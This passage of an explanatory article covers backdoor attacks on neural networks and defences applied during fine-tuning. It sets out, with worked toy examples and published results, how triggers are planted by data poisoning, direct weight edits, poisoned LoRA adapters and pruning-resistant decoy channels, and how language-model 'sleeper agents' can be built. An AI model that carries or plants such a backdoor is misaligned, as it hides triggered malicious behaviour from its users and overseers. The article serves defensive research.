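# Backdoor defences during fine-tuning that suppress trigger-driven activations

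## What is a backdoor, and what can a defence do during fine-tuning?

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a neural network shows only when its input contains a trigger, such as a small patch on an image or a particular phrase in a text. The network behaves normally on all other inputs, so ordinary tests do not reveal the backdoor. The trigger switches on activity inside the network that forces the target output, which the attacker chose in advance. The target output is usually a class in an image classifier, and may be a harmful answer or a command in a language model. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a language model's backdoor as a learned conditional instruction to do something malicious when a particular phrase appears.

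Fine-tuning trains an existing network further, usually on far less data than the original training used. Most people who use someone else's model change its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, at this stage, so it is a natural time to weaken a backdoor or keep one from forming. One family of defences suppresses the internal activity that the trigger sets off. Some of these methods remove the responsible parts of the network, some scale them down or cap their output, and others change the quantity that training minimises. Researchers developed most of them on image classifiers, and since 2025 much of the work has moved to language models.

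### How a backdoor gets into a model

The standard example of a backdoor comes from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017). The attacker poisons the training set by stamping a small patch on copies of a fraction of the training images, giving the copies the label he wants the patch to produce, and mixing them in with the clean images. Training then goes on more or less as usual, adjusting the weights to reduce the network's errors over the whole set. Because the patch is the one feature that reliably predicts the label on the stamped images, the network learns to use it, alongside what it learns from the clean images.

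Gu and colleagues first tried this on handwritten digits, with a classifier that got 99.5% of clean images right. One of their triggers was a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner, which is always dark in the clean images. They ran the attack for all 90 ways of mislabelling one digit as another. In every case, the network missed the attacker's label on at most 0.09% of triggered images, and its error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. A user who tested such a network on held-out clean digits would have no reason to reject it.

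They then tested backdoors on American traffic signs, using triggers about the size of a Post-it note: a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower. With each trigger, the network classified more than 90% of triggered stop signs as speed-limit signs. Average accuracy on clean signs stayed between 87.1% and 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for a network without a backdoor. But with the bomb trigger, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%, which a careful user might have noticed. The researchers also stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

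Later attackers made the poison harder to spot. The survey *Backdoor Learning* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes triggers too faint for a person to see, and poisoned images that carry their correct label, so comparing images with labels reveals no mismatch. Triggers for language models vary even more. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists single words, long text templates, topics and cues that carry over from one language to another. It distinguishes backdoors from cases where fine-tuning weakens a model's safety training in general, which require no trigger.

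An attacker who can reach the stored weights can also plant a backdoor by editing them directly, which Gu and colleagues included among the attacker's options. In their 2020 survey, Li and colleagues describe an attack that flipped 84 of the 88 million bits storing an image classifier's weights. A direct edit leaves no poisoned examples for a defender to find, so any evidence is in the weights and the activations they produce.

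### Activations and channels

A neural network consists of layers of simple units, or neurons. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds them up together with a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed function. A common choice of function, called ReLU, replaces negative sums with zero. The number that comes out is the unit's activation. For a whole layer this is

activations = φ(W × inputs + constants),

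where W is the table (matrix) of the layer's weights and φ is the fixed function. The next layer takes these activations as its inputs.

Image classifiers mostly use convolutional layers, whose units are grouped into channels. A channel has one small filter, a grid of weights that slides across the image and gives one activation at each position. The digit classifier in *BadNets* had 16 filters of 5 by 5 weights in its first layer. Each turned a 28-by-28 image into a 24-by-24 map of activations, which were high wherever the image resembled the filter's pattern. Each channel therefore detects one feature, and a defender who sets one of these channels to zero removes all 576 of its activations. Language models have no such filters, so defences for them work on neurons in other kinds of layer, or on patterns spread over many neurons.

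Gu and colleagues found units in their networks that were dedicated to detecting the trigger. In the digit classifier, some first-layer filters detected only the trigger. The traffic-sign network had no such filters in its early layers, but its last convolutional layer had three groups of neurons that were active if and only if the trigger was in the image. The other neurons in that layer responded the same way with and without the trigger.

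A further experiment linked these neurons to the misbehaviour. The researchers retrained the American network on clean Swedish signs, changing only the layers after the convolutional ones. The neurons still fired on the trigger. The new network classified 74.9% of clean Swedish signs correctly but only 61.6% of triggered ones, compared with 70.2% of triggered ones for a network that had never been backdoored. When the researchers multiplied the input weights of the trigger neurons by 20 before retraining, accuracy fell to 45.1% on triggered signs and 68.3% on clean ones. This suggests that turning these neurons down should weaken the backdoor, which every defence in this family assumes. The experiment is weaker evidence about fine-tuning in general, because the retraining did not change the layers that held the trigger neurons, though plain fine-tuning of all the weights may also fail to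 remove the backdoor.

### A toy classifier

A network small enough to work out by hand makes the mechanism easier to follow. Suppose a classifier has two classes, A and B, and three channels. Channel a detects features of class A, channel b detects features of class B, and channel t detects the trigger. The letters also stand for the channels' activations. The classifier computes two scores and picks the class with the higher one:

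score of A = 3a

score of B = 3b + 4t

The attacker's target output is B, and the term 4t is the backdoor.

| Image | a | b | t | Score of A | Score of B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, clean | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | A |
| A, with trigger | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 8 | B |
| B, clean | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | B |
| B, with trigger | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 11 | B |

On clean images t is zero, so the weight of 4 does not affect any score and no test on clean images can expose it. When an A image contains the trigger, channel a still adds 3 points to A's score, but B scores higher whenever 4t is greater than 3, that is, whenever t exceeds 0.75. A defence therefore only has to reduce the trigger's contribution from 8 points to below 3, not eliminate it. It can do so by reducing the activation t, the weight of 4, or both.

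The toy example has one channel that responds only to the trigger, but in a real network a channel that responds to the trigger may also help to recognise a legitimate class. Suppressing that channel then reduces accuracy.

### Fine-tuning and LoRA adapters

Full fine-tuning updates every weight in the network. This takes a lot of memory for a large language model, so many people train a LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter instead. LoRA freezes a layer's original weight matrix W and trains only two thin matrices, U and V, so that the layer computes with W + UV. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. At a rank of 8, U has eight columns and V has eight rows, and together they hold 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many.

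The resulting adapter is a small file that its maker can publish separately and others can attach to the same base model or merge into it. This gives attackers another way to spread a backdoor. Li and colleagues point out in their 2026 survey that an attacker who publishes a backdoored adapter doesn't need to control anyone else's training and only has to wait for users to download it. The base model can be entirely clean.

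### What the defender has to work with

Defences during fine-tuning address two situations. In the repair setting, the model may already have a backdoor, and the defender fine-tunes it on a small, trusted dataset. In the poisoned-data setting, the starting model is clean, but the fine-tuning data may contain triggered examples.

In the repair setting, the defender needs access to the model's weights. If she can only query the model over the internet, she can filter its inputs and outputs but cannot change the model, as Li and colleagues note in the 2020 survey. She usually does not know the trigger, the target output, or even whether there is a backdoor. Her clean data contain no example of the trigger, so in the toy classifier she would never see channel t active. She has to identify it indirectly, for instance because it stays inactive on clean data, or reconstruct a likely trigger first.

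The defender in the poisoned-data setting has more control because she runs the training herself. She can drop examples, alter the loss (the measure of error that training reduces) or limit how far the weights move. Her data contain the trigger, but nothing marks the examples that carry it, and she may have no other data that she knows are clean. If she does have some clean data, she can also train first and then try to repair the model as one that is possibly backdoored.

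A team that downloads an unfamiliar model and fine-tunes it on text collected from the web faces both problems at once, since the model may already contain a backdoor and the text may introduce one. A defence that works against one problem won't necessarily work in this case, because defences against backdoored models rely on clean fine-tuning data, while defences against poisoned data rely on a clean starting model.

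### Attack success rate and clean accuracy

Nearly every experiment measures clean accuracy and the attack success rate (ASR). Clean accuracy is accuracy on inputs without a trigger. The ASR is the share of triggered inputs that produce the target output, leaving out inputs whose correct output is already the target.

Suppose a test set has 1,000 images, 100 from each of ten classes, and the attacker's target is class B. Without the trigger, the network classifies 940 images correctly, so its clean accuracy is 94%. The tester then adds the trigger to the 900 images that don't belong to B, and the network assigns 855 of them to B. The attack success rate (ASR) is therefore 855/900, or 95%. After a defence, the network might assign only 27 of the 900 to B and classify 925 of the clean images correctly. The ASR would then have fallen to 3%, and clean accuracy would have fallen by 1.5 percentage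 points.

The tester has to exclude the B images because, as the last row of the toy table shows, they are classified as B with or without a backdoor. If they were kept in, a network with no backdoor would show an ASR of about 10% just for recognising B. Li and colleagues' 2020 definition does not mention this exclusion, so differences of a few percentage points between ASR figures from different papers are not always meaningful. Zero is not quite the right goal, because a network with no backdoor also occasionally mistakes a triggered image for B. A low ASR can also mislead, since it covers only the trigger that the tester tried.

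### Why this matters now

Many organisations build on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Li and colleagues (2026) call the open sharing of LoRA adapters and merged weights commonplace. In November 2026, Microsoft published two warnings about this supply chain. Both concern agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with tools such as a command line.

Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (10 November 2026) reported that changing fewer than ten neurons could give a capable agent model a backdoor. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* reports that the edited model behaves normally in standard safety evaluations and that Microsoft had not seen anyone use the technique in a real attack. In *Trained to betray* (12 November 2026), Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues warned that poisoned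 datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code. A user with edited weights or a poisoned checkpoint is in the repair setting, while a user with a poisoned dataset is in the poisoned-data setting.

Microsoft's main advice on edited weights is to compare a model with its original. Help Net Security explains that legitimate fine-tuning shifts weights broadly, whereas an implanted backdoor tends to show up as large changes in a few places. Microsoft also found that advanced AI agents could pick out such edits. Kevin Kirkwood, the security chief of Exabeam, objected in ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* that Microsoft gave no detection or false-positive rates, and that catching experimental edits does not prove much about an attacker who designs around the scanner. The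 objection seems fair, and Microsoft researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos concedes that no scan can prove a model safe. The comparison also requires a trustworthy original. If the only version the publisher released already contained the backdoor, there is no clean version to compare it with, and a user who still wants the model has to try to train the backdoor out.

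## Why does ordinary fine-tuning often leave a backdoor in place, and which changes to the training help?

Fine-tuning a model on clean data sometimes removes a backdoor, but it often leaves the backdoor almost intact. This is because fine-tuning changes a weight only to the extent that the weight contributes to errors on the training data, and a backdoor causes hardly any errors on clean data.

### The gradient of an inactive channel

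The usual loss for a classifier, called cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. In the toy classifier, the probability of class B is

p = e^(score of B) / (e^(score of A) + e^(score of B)).

Each training step changes every weight by a small amount:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient,

where the gradient is the rate at which the loss rises as the weight increases. Let v be the weight of 4 that carries channel t's activation to the score of B. Its gradient on a single image is

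gradient of v = (p − y) × t,

where y is 1 for an image of class B and 0 for an image of class A. On clean images t is zero, so the gradient is zero and v stays at 4 however long the training lasts.

The weights that feed into channel t don't change either. Their gradient is

gradient of an incoming weight = (p − y) × v × input × s,

where s is 1 if the channel is active and 0 if it is inactive, as channel t is on clean images.

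Fine-tuning could still defeat the backdoor by raising the weight on channel a from 3 to above 8, so that A outscores B even with the trigger. But the network already classifies clean A images correctly, so p is small and this weight grows very slowly. At a learning rate of 0.01, getting it above 8 would take nearly 300,000 steps, even if every training image belonged to A. Weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each step, would take about 200,000 steps to bring v low enough at typical settings. A typical repair experiment runs for about 1,000 steps.

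Real channels rarely have zero activation on clean data. Suppose t is 0.1 on clean images and still 2 on triggered ones. Each clean A image then gives v a gradient of 0.0069, which pushes it down, and each clean B image gives a gradient of −0.0032, which pushes it up. With equal numbers of both, v falls by about 0.00002 per step at a learning rate of 0.01. After 1,000 steps it is still 3.98. The backdoor works until v drops below 1.5, and getting there would take well over 100,000 steps.

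The weights into the channel learn faster than v, because their gradient has a factor of v, which is 4, while the gradient of v has a factor of t, which is 0.1. But this doesn't help much. If training lowers the channel's constant, the leak of 0.1 nearly disappears within a few hundred steps, and so do the gradients. By then the trigger's activation has only fallen from 2 to about 1.9, so it still adds 7.6 points to B's score.

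The gradient of v is the product of the error, p − y, and the activation, t, and both are small on ordinary clean data. Learning is much quicker if some clean images strongly activate the channel. A clean A image with t = 1 would be misclassified as B and would give v a gradient of 0.73, about 100 times as large as before.

Researchers disagree about the main reason fine-tuning leaves a backdoor in place. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue in *BAN* that clean data do not activate the backdoor. Zhu, Wei and colleagues argue in *Enhancing Fine-Tuning based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization* that the network already fits the clean data, so its errors are too small to change any weight much. They fine-tuned a backdoored network for 100 epochs (passes through the data) on 5% of the training images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The attack success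 rate of Blended, which mixes a faint picture into the whole image, fell only from 97.71% to 82.22%. In the last convolutional layer, the gradients were tiny, and those of the backdoor-related neurons were about the same size as the rest. This favours the explanation from small errors, at least for that layer and attack, since inactive trigger channels would have had smaller gradients than their neighbours.

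### Can a better learning rate solve the problem?

Sha, He and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks*, argued that elaborate defences are mostly unnecessary. They found that a high learning rate quickly removes a network's backdoor but damages its accuracy on clean data, while a low rate preserves both the backdoor and the accuracy. For about ten epochs, their method, super-fine-tuning, repeatedly raises the rate from 0.0003 to 0.1 and lowers it again. It then reduces the peak to 0.001 so the network can recover its accuracy.

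On a CIFAR-10 network with the Blended backdoor, conventional fine-tuning left the ASR at 97.8% after 100 epochs. Super-fine-tuning cut it from nearly 100% to about 8% and kept clean accuracy at 93.7%. Sha and colleagues consider that ASR in line with the rate for clean images. Conventional fine-tuning did better when the user was adapting the model to a new task. In one test with a backdoored image encoder (a network that turns images into features for other classifiers), fine-tuning the whole model for one epoch cut the ASR from 99.8% to 12.7%.

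A higher learning rate can't help if the gradient is exactly zero, so these results suggest that the trigger channels in real networks are not fully isolated from clean data. The results also depend on having plenty of clean data. The main experiments used the entire clean training set. With a tenth of that set and the same peak learning rate, the Blended backdoor on CIFAR-10 kept an ASR of 95.4%. Raising the peak to 0.3 removed most backdoors even with the smaller set, but clean accuracy in the Blended case fell from 91.9% to 88.1%.

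Super-fine-tuning also left the model faster to backdoor again than a clean network. After it had reduced the ASR of a BadNets backdoor to 7.3%, an attacker who could train the model again restored it to 93.5% within two epochs, while planting the same backdoor in a clean network took seven. The other defences that Sha and colleagues tested had the same weakness.

Their experiments all poisoned 10% of the training images, a share that favours plain fine-tuning. Min, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning*, varied the share from 20% down to 0.5%. Plain fine-tuning worked well at 10% and above and mostly failed at 5% and below. Trying learning rates of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 did not solve the problem, because the higher rates reduced accuracy too much.

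Min and colleagues looked for the reason in the network's features, the activations that reach its final layer. At a poisoning rate of 10%, triggered images formed a separate cluster, and retraining the final layer alone was enough to break that cluster's link to the target class. At 1%, triggered images were mixed in with genuine images of the target class. In the toy classifier, the trigger switches on channel b as well as channel t, so any final layer that recognises B through channel b will also classify triggered images as B.

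The poisoning rate doesn't fully explain which backdoors survive. Zhu and colleagues also poisoned 10% of the images, and their Blended backdoor survived. Results for plain fine-tuning vary widely even on the simple BadNets attack. It left an attack success rate of 1.70% in Zhu and colleagues' experiments, which used a learning rate of 0.01, and 87.81% in Xu and colleagues' experiments, which used 0.005. The networks and training recipes differed too, so the learning rate may not be the only cause. But a new defence can look much better than plain fine-tuning partly because the plain version was poorly tuned.

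### Two speech models

Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026) provide newer evidence from speech models in *You Are the Trigger*. Their trigger is a particular person's voice. When that person speaks, the model writes "I am hacked" instead of a transcript. They planted the backdoor in OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper-medium and in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 language model that takes audio as input, then fine-tuned both on clean speech. They did this for each of two target speakers.

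| Model and target speaker | Before | After VoxPopuli | After VoxCeleb without the target | After VoxCeleb with the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper, Dev Patel | 55.4% | 2.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Whisper, Naomi Watts | 66.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen, Dev Patel | 41.8% | 19.2% | 2.8% | 0.0% |
| Qwen, Naomi Watts | 50.9% | 45.7% | 30.2% | 0.0% |

Any clean fine-tuning removed or nearly removed the backdoor from Whisper. In Qwen, Krčo and colleagues found that fine-tuning on VoxPopuli, a collection of recorded speech, reduced the average share of the target speaker's clips that set off the backdoor only from 46.5% to 32.5%.

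The last column fits the derivation well. Clean recordings of the target contain the trigger together with the correct transcript, so the trigger activations and the error are both large, and the model unlearns the link. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't normally arrange this. Whisper also recovered without the target's voice, which suggests that other voices partly activated the backdoor, and some similar voices did set it off by mistake. But this leakage can't be the whole explanation. With a different target speaker, the Qwen model misfired on 26% of clean clips in one benchmark where Whisper never did, yet Qwen's backdoors survived better. The evidence covers two speakers and one kind of attack, so the cause remains open. Language models that users fine-tune through LoRA adapters are harder still to clean, because LoRA is poor at removing backdoors.

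A defender could remove or reset suspicious channels before fine-tuning, as Fine-Pruning and the two-stage method TSBD do, or keep every channel and change the training so that the backdoor's weights receive larger updates.

### Neural Attention Distillation: copying a fine-tuned network's attention

Li, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Attention Distillation*, add a second goal to fine-tuning. The network must classify clean images correctly, and its internal activity must also resemble that of a copy that has already had some fine-tuning. The method compares attention maps, which record how active a layer is at each position in the image. (They are unrelated to the attention mechanism of language models.) The map adds up the squared activations of all the layer's channels at each position:

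attention at a position = sum over channels of (activation)².

Squaring gives most weight to the strongest activations. The method has two steps:

1. The defender fine-tunes a copy of the backdoored network on her clean data. This copy is the teacher, and its weights then stay fixed.
2. She trains the original network, the student, on the same data with the loss

loss = cross-entropy + β × sum over chosen layers of the distance between the teacher's and the student's attention maps.

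Both maps are first scaled to length 1, so only the relative sizes of their values matter, and β sets the strength of the second term. Suppose each map has two positions, one on the object in the middle of the image and one in an empty corner. The student's attention at these positions is 4 and 1, and the teacher's is 4 and 0. After scaling, these become (0.97, 0.24) and (1, 0), which are about 0.24 apart. Training reduces this distance by making the student less active in the corner. The distance produces a gradient even on an image that the student already classifies correctly.

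The method works only if the trigger draws attention to regions that get less attention in a fine-tuned copy, and if some of this shows on clean images. If the trigger channel were zero on every clean image, it would add nothing to either attention map, and the extra term would not change its weights. Li and colleagues shift, flip and partly cover their training images, as is common for image classifiers, and they suggest that clean data might reveal the backdoor because the resulting black edges resemble the black-and-white patch of a BadNets trigger. Such images would be the t = 1 case above, with the correct label.

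In tests on six attacks, using 5% of the clean training data, the defence reduced the average attack success rate from 99.04% to 7.22%, compared with 37.36% for plain fine-tuning. Clean accuracy fell from 83.50% to 80.83%. However, β was chosen separately for each attack, which a defender who doesn't know the attack cannot do.

Neural Attention Distillation did less well in later tests. In *Eliminating Backdoor Triggers for Deep Neural Networks Using Attention Relation Graph Distillation*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2022) found that it left a non-negligible attack success rate, which they attributed to its comparing each attention map only with its counterpart. Their own version also matches the relations between different maps. When Zhu and colleagues tested Neural Attention Distillation against ten attacks, the average attack success rate was 23.69%, and the rate for the Blended attack was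 55.04%.

### FT-SAM: shrinking the large weights

Zhu and colleagues noticed that the neurons most involved in a backdoor tend to have large weights. They measured involvement by how much a neuron's activation changes when the trigger is added to an image. Across ten attacks, this change rose with the overall size (norm) of the neuron's weights. Their method, FT-SAM, exploits this pattern with sharpness-aware minimisation, a training technique that looks for weights whose loss stays low even after a small disturbance. The problem it solves is

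minimise over w the maximum over ε of L(w + ε),

where w stands for all the weights, ε for the disturbance and L for the cross-entropy loss on clean data. FT-SAM limits the disturbance relative to the size of each weight: if every εᵢ is divided by the size of its weight wᵢ, the resulting list of numbers may have a length of at most ρ. Large weights can therefore move further than small ones. Each training step has three parts:

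1. Compute the gradient g on a batch of clean images.
2. Find the disturbance that raises the loss most, approximately εᵢ = ρ × wᵢ² × gᵢ / N, where N is the length of the list of all wᵢ × gᵢ.
3. Compute the gradient again at the disturbed weights w + ε, and use it to update the original weights w.

For the clean A image with t = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, the disturbance lowers the weight on channel a from 3 to about 1.5 and raises v from 4 to about 4.26. The probability of the wrong class rises from 7% to 25%, and the gradient of v becomes nearly four times as large. FT-SAM thus restores the error that was missing in plain fine-tuning, but not the missing activation, because a weight with a gradient of exactly zero gets no disturbance. It works only when the backdoor neurons have large weights and at least some activity on clean data.

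Zhu and colleagues found that, in real networks, FT-SAM produced much larger gradients than plain fine-tuning, especially for the backdoor-related neurons. The weight norms of those neurons then shrank the most. The table gives some of their ASR results on CIFAR-10 with 5% clean data. SSBA uses a different faint trigger for each image, and WaNet slightly warps the image.

| Attack | No defence | Plain fine-tuning | Neural Attention Distillation | FT-SAM |
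|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 93.79% | 1.70% | 1.96% | 1.63% |
| Blended | 97.71% | 82.22% | 55.04% | 4.91% |
| SSBA | 97.07% | 90.04% | 70.77% | 2.80% |
| WaNet | 98.90% | 1.26% | 0.73% | 0.96% |
| Average of ten attacks | 95.71% | 38.81% | 23.69% | 2.47% |

FT-SAM helps most against attacks that plain fine-tuning fails to remove, and adds almost nothing against BadNets and WaNet. Average clean accuracy rose from 91.24% to 92.10%, but only because two of the attacks had left their networks at about 84.5% before FT-SAM was applied. For the other eight attacks, clean accuracy fell by about half a percentage point. It fell further on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, from 56.35% to 52.18%, while the average attack success rate fell to 1.16%.

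The choice of ρ may need more care than Zhu and colleagues' results suggest. They used 2 on CIFAR-10 and found that a wide range of values worked. Min and colleagues, who built a simplified version before the original code was available, found 2 too weak and used 8.

### Feature Shift Tuning: moving away from the old classifier

Min and colleagues focus on the final layer, or head, which turns features into class scores. They first tried two simple changes that both replace the head's weights with random numbers, which immediately erases the weight of 4 in the toy classifier. FT-init then trains the whole network. FE-tuning freezes the random head and trains only the layers before it (the feature extractor), so the features have to change to suit the new head.

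On four attacks at poisoning rates of 1% and 0.5%, the averages were as follows:

| Method | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 94.68% | 89.94% |
| Retraining the head only | 94.35% | 90.91% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 92.61% | 74.36% |
| FT-init | 93.64% | 52.60% |
| FE-tuning | 91.81% | 15.11% |

Resetting the head is not enough if triggered images still have much the same features as the target class, because a new head trained on those features relearns the association. FE-tuning does better because it forces the features to shift, but its frozen random head reduces accuracy.

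Feature Shift Tuning tries to get the benefit of both. It starts from a random head, trains the whole network, and penalises any resemblance between the new head w and the original head w₀:

loss = cross-entropy + α × ⟨w, w₀⟩, with the length of w fixed at the length of w₀.

The inner product ⟨w, w₀⟩ multiplies each new weight by the old weight in the same position and adds up the results. In the toy classifier, the old weights are 3, 3 and 4, so the inner product is 9 + 9 + 16 = 34 for an unchanged head and −34 for a fully reversed one. Without the fixed length, training could keep lowering the penalty forever by making the weights larger in the opposite direction. The strength α balances the penalty against classification.

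Ten epochs of fine-tuning on clean images are enough. For each batch, the defender computes the cross-entropy gradient for the feature extractor and the full-loss gradient for the head, updates both, and then scales the head back to its fixed length.

The penalty avoids the zero-gradient problem in the head. Its gradient with respect to v is 4α whatever the images contain, so it pushes v down even when t is always zero. By design, it also pushes down the useful weight of 3 on channel b. If the new head can't recognise class B in the old way, the feature extractor has to represent B differently, which can separate B from the triggered images. The method therefore relies on the backdoor's dependence on the old match between features and head, and doesn't require large backdoor weights or finding the trigger neurons.

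On CIFAR-10 with a larger network, Min and colleagues tested 19 combinations of attack and poisoning rate. Feature Shift Tuning reduced the average attack success rate from 88.20% to 2.68%, while clean accuracy fell from 93.83% to 92.37%. Their simplified version of FT-SAM left an attack success rate of 13.21%. Feature Shift Tuning still worked with only 50 clean images in some tests. It was less effective on VGG19, an older network whose head has several layers, until they applied the penalty to all of those layers.

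The penalty doesn't always add much, however. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, Min and colleagues used a network already trained on a much larger image collection. Feature Shift Tuning reached an average ASR of 0.34% and FT-init reached 0.38%, so resetting the head accounted for nearly all of the reduction. Both methods lowered clean accuracy by almost the same amount, about five percentage points.

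### BAN: fine-tuning under noise that wakes the backdoor

BAN tries to supply the missing activation by adding noise to the network's neurons until clean images set off the backdoor. It multiplies each neuron's incoming weights by 1 + δ and its bias by 1 + ξ, then searches within a limit for the δ and ξ that maximize the loss on clean images. The search starts from random values and updates them with repeated gradient steps.

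The noise affects ordinary and backdoor neurons differently. When it disturbs ordinary neurons, the network's mistakes spread over all the classes. Backdoor neurons are a shortcut to the target class, so disturbing them sends clean images there. Xu and colleagues use this difference to detect backdoored networks, and they use the same noise to repair them. The defender finds the noise and then trains the original weights w and constants c with the loss

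loss = L(w, c) + λ × L((1 + δ)w, (1 + ξ)c),

where L is again the cross-entropy on clean images with their correct labels. The first term preserves ordinary accuracy. The second teaches the network to give the right answer even when the noise pushes it towards the target class.

Suppose that channel t receives a weighted input of 0.4 from a clean A image and has a constant of −0.5. The sum is −0.1, so ReLU makes the activation zero and plain fine-tuning can't change the channel. Noise of 30% can raise the sum to 1.3 × 0.4 − 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.17, which activates the channel. If the noise also weakens channel a and the score of A by 30%, and strengthens the score of B by 30%, the gradient of v rises from zero to about 0.08, more than ten times the gradient with a leak of 0.1. BAN therefore relies on moderate noise being enough to activate the backdoor neurons, and this noise would not activate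 a channel with a constant of −5.

Xu and colleagues tested BAN against five attacks on CIFAR-10 with 5% clean data, 25 epochs and λ = 0.5. BAN reduced the average attack success rate (ASR) from 99.32% to 2.21%, compared with 38.76% for plain fine-tuning, and clean accuracy fell from 93.80% to 92.43%. The results of plain fine-tuning varied widely by attack. ASR was still 87.81% for BadNets and 99.99% for Blended, but it fell below 5% for WaNet and two other attacks without any noise. Clean data must therefore have affected those three backdoors, contrary to the general explanation that Xu and colleagues give for why plain fine-tuning fails.

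The tests on larger images included only these three easier attacks. On a 200-class subset of ImageNet, plain fine-tuning left attack success rates of 0.42% to 0.82%, and BAN left 0.58% to 2.68%. BAN kept clean accuracy about two to three percentage points higher than plain fine-tuning did, but still roughly five to seven points below that of the original networks. On this dataset, the noise helped preserve accuracy, but the experiments give no evidence that it removes backdoors that plain fine-tuning would leave.

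## How can the channels that carry a trigger be found and removed?

If a defender knew the trigger, she could find the channels that respond to it by measuring how much each one changes when the trigger is added, as Zhu and colleagues did. Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, call this the trigger-activated change:

trigger-activated change of channel k = average over images x of ‖Fₖ(x) − Fₖ(x with trigger)‖,

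where Fₖ(x) is the channel's map of activations and the double bars give the overall size of the difference. In the toy classifier, the change is 0 for channels a and b and 2 for channel t, so t is the one to remove.

A defender who doesn't have the trigger has to identify the channels that carry it from the network's weights or its behaviour on clean data. As signs of these channels, researchers have tried low activity on clean images, unusually strong incoming weights, and two measures of how channels behave when the network is trained to unlearn its task.

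### Fine-Pruning: removing the quietest channels

Gu and colleagues had found neurons that were active only when the trigger was in the image. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, turned this into a rule. A channel's score is its average activation on clean data, and the lowest scores go first:

1. Run clean images through the network and record the average activation of each channel in the last convolutional layer.
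2. Remove the least active channel and measure the accuracy on clean images.
3. Repeat until accuracy falls below a chosen limit.
4. Fine-tune the remaining network on clean data.

With equal numbers of clean A and B images, the averages in the toy classifier are 0.5 for a, 0.5 for b and 0 for t. The defender removes t first, and a triggered A image then scores 3 for A and 0 for B. She stops there because removing a or b as well would leave the network unable to recognise one of the classes.

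Liu and colleagues tested pruning channels from one layer of a face recogniser whose trigger was a particular pair of sunglasses, a spoken-digit recogniser whose trigger was a noise pattern, and a traffic-sign detector whose trigger was a Post-it note. Pruning first removed channels that no input activated, which had no effect. It then removed channels that only the trigger activated, and finally channels needed for clean inputs. The attacks' success rates fell sharply once 68% to 82% of the layer's channels were gone.

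A defender can't observe that collapse, so she has to use clean accuracy to decide when to stop. When Liu and colleagues stopped after clean accuracy had dropped by about four percentage points, the ASR had fallen from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs. The traffic-sign attack counts any misclassification as a success, which makes its rate harder to lower.

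They then designed an attack to withstand pruning. The attacker trains a clean network, removes its dormant channels, and trains the smaller network on poisoned data, so that clean and backdoor behaviour must share the remaining channels. She then puts the removed channels back as decoys, with constants low enough to keep them inactive.

In the toy classifier, such an attacker would keep t at zero and train channel b to reach 2 on triggered images, while it stays at 1 on clean B images. A triggered A image then scores 3 for A and 6 for B. The average clean activation of b is still 0.5, so the defender prunes the decoy t and the backdoor still works. In the face recogniser, the backdoor kept working until pruning had pushed clean accuracy below 23%. In the speech recogniser, reducing the attack success rate to 13% now lowered accuracy by 55 points.

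Fine-tuning alone has the opposite weakness: it hardly changes quiet channels, but it can change busy ones. Liu and colleagues therefore combined the two. If the attacker hides the backdoor in quiet channels, pruning removes them, and if she moves it into busy ones, fine-tuning can reach it. Their ASR results were:

| Backdoor | Attack | No defence | Fine-tuning only | Fine-Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
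| Faces | Ordinary | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Faces | Prepared for pruning | 99.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Speech | Ordinary | 77.0% | 43.5% | 2.0% |
| Speech | Prepared for pruning | 78.0% | 52.0% | 0% |
| Traffic signs | Ordinary | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% |
| Traffic signs | Prepared for pruning | 89.9% | 41.9% | 36.6% |

Fine-Pruning never lowered clean accuracy by more than 0.2 points. If the neurons of an ordinary backdoor get almost no gradient during fine-tuning, then fine-tuning should work better against the prepared attack. The traffic-sign results fit this explanation well, since fine-tuning weakened the prepared attack much more than the ordinary one. But in the speech results, fine-tuning weakened the ordinary attack more. Fine-tuning alone also removed the ordinary face backdoor, which the explanation doesn't predict.

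Fine-Pruning did much worse against newer attacks. In *Reconstructive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, Li, Lyu and colleagues (2023) gave it 500 clean images and tested it on twelve attacks, most of them newer. The average attack success rate (ASR) after pruning was still 56.45%, and they concluded that low activity on clean inputs does not identify backdoor neurons accurately enough.

### Channel Lipschitzness-based Pruning: looking only at the weights

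A trigger is a small change to an image that causes a large change in the output, so some channels must amplify it. Zheng and colleagues measure this with a channel's Lipschitz constant, the smallest number L for which

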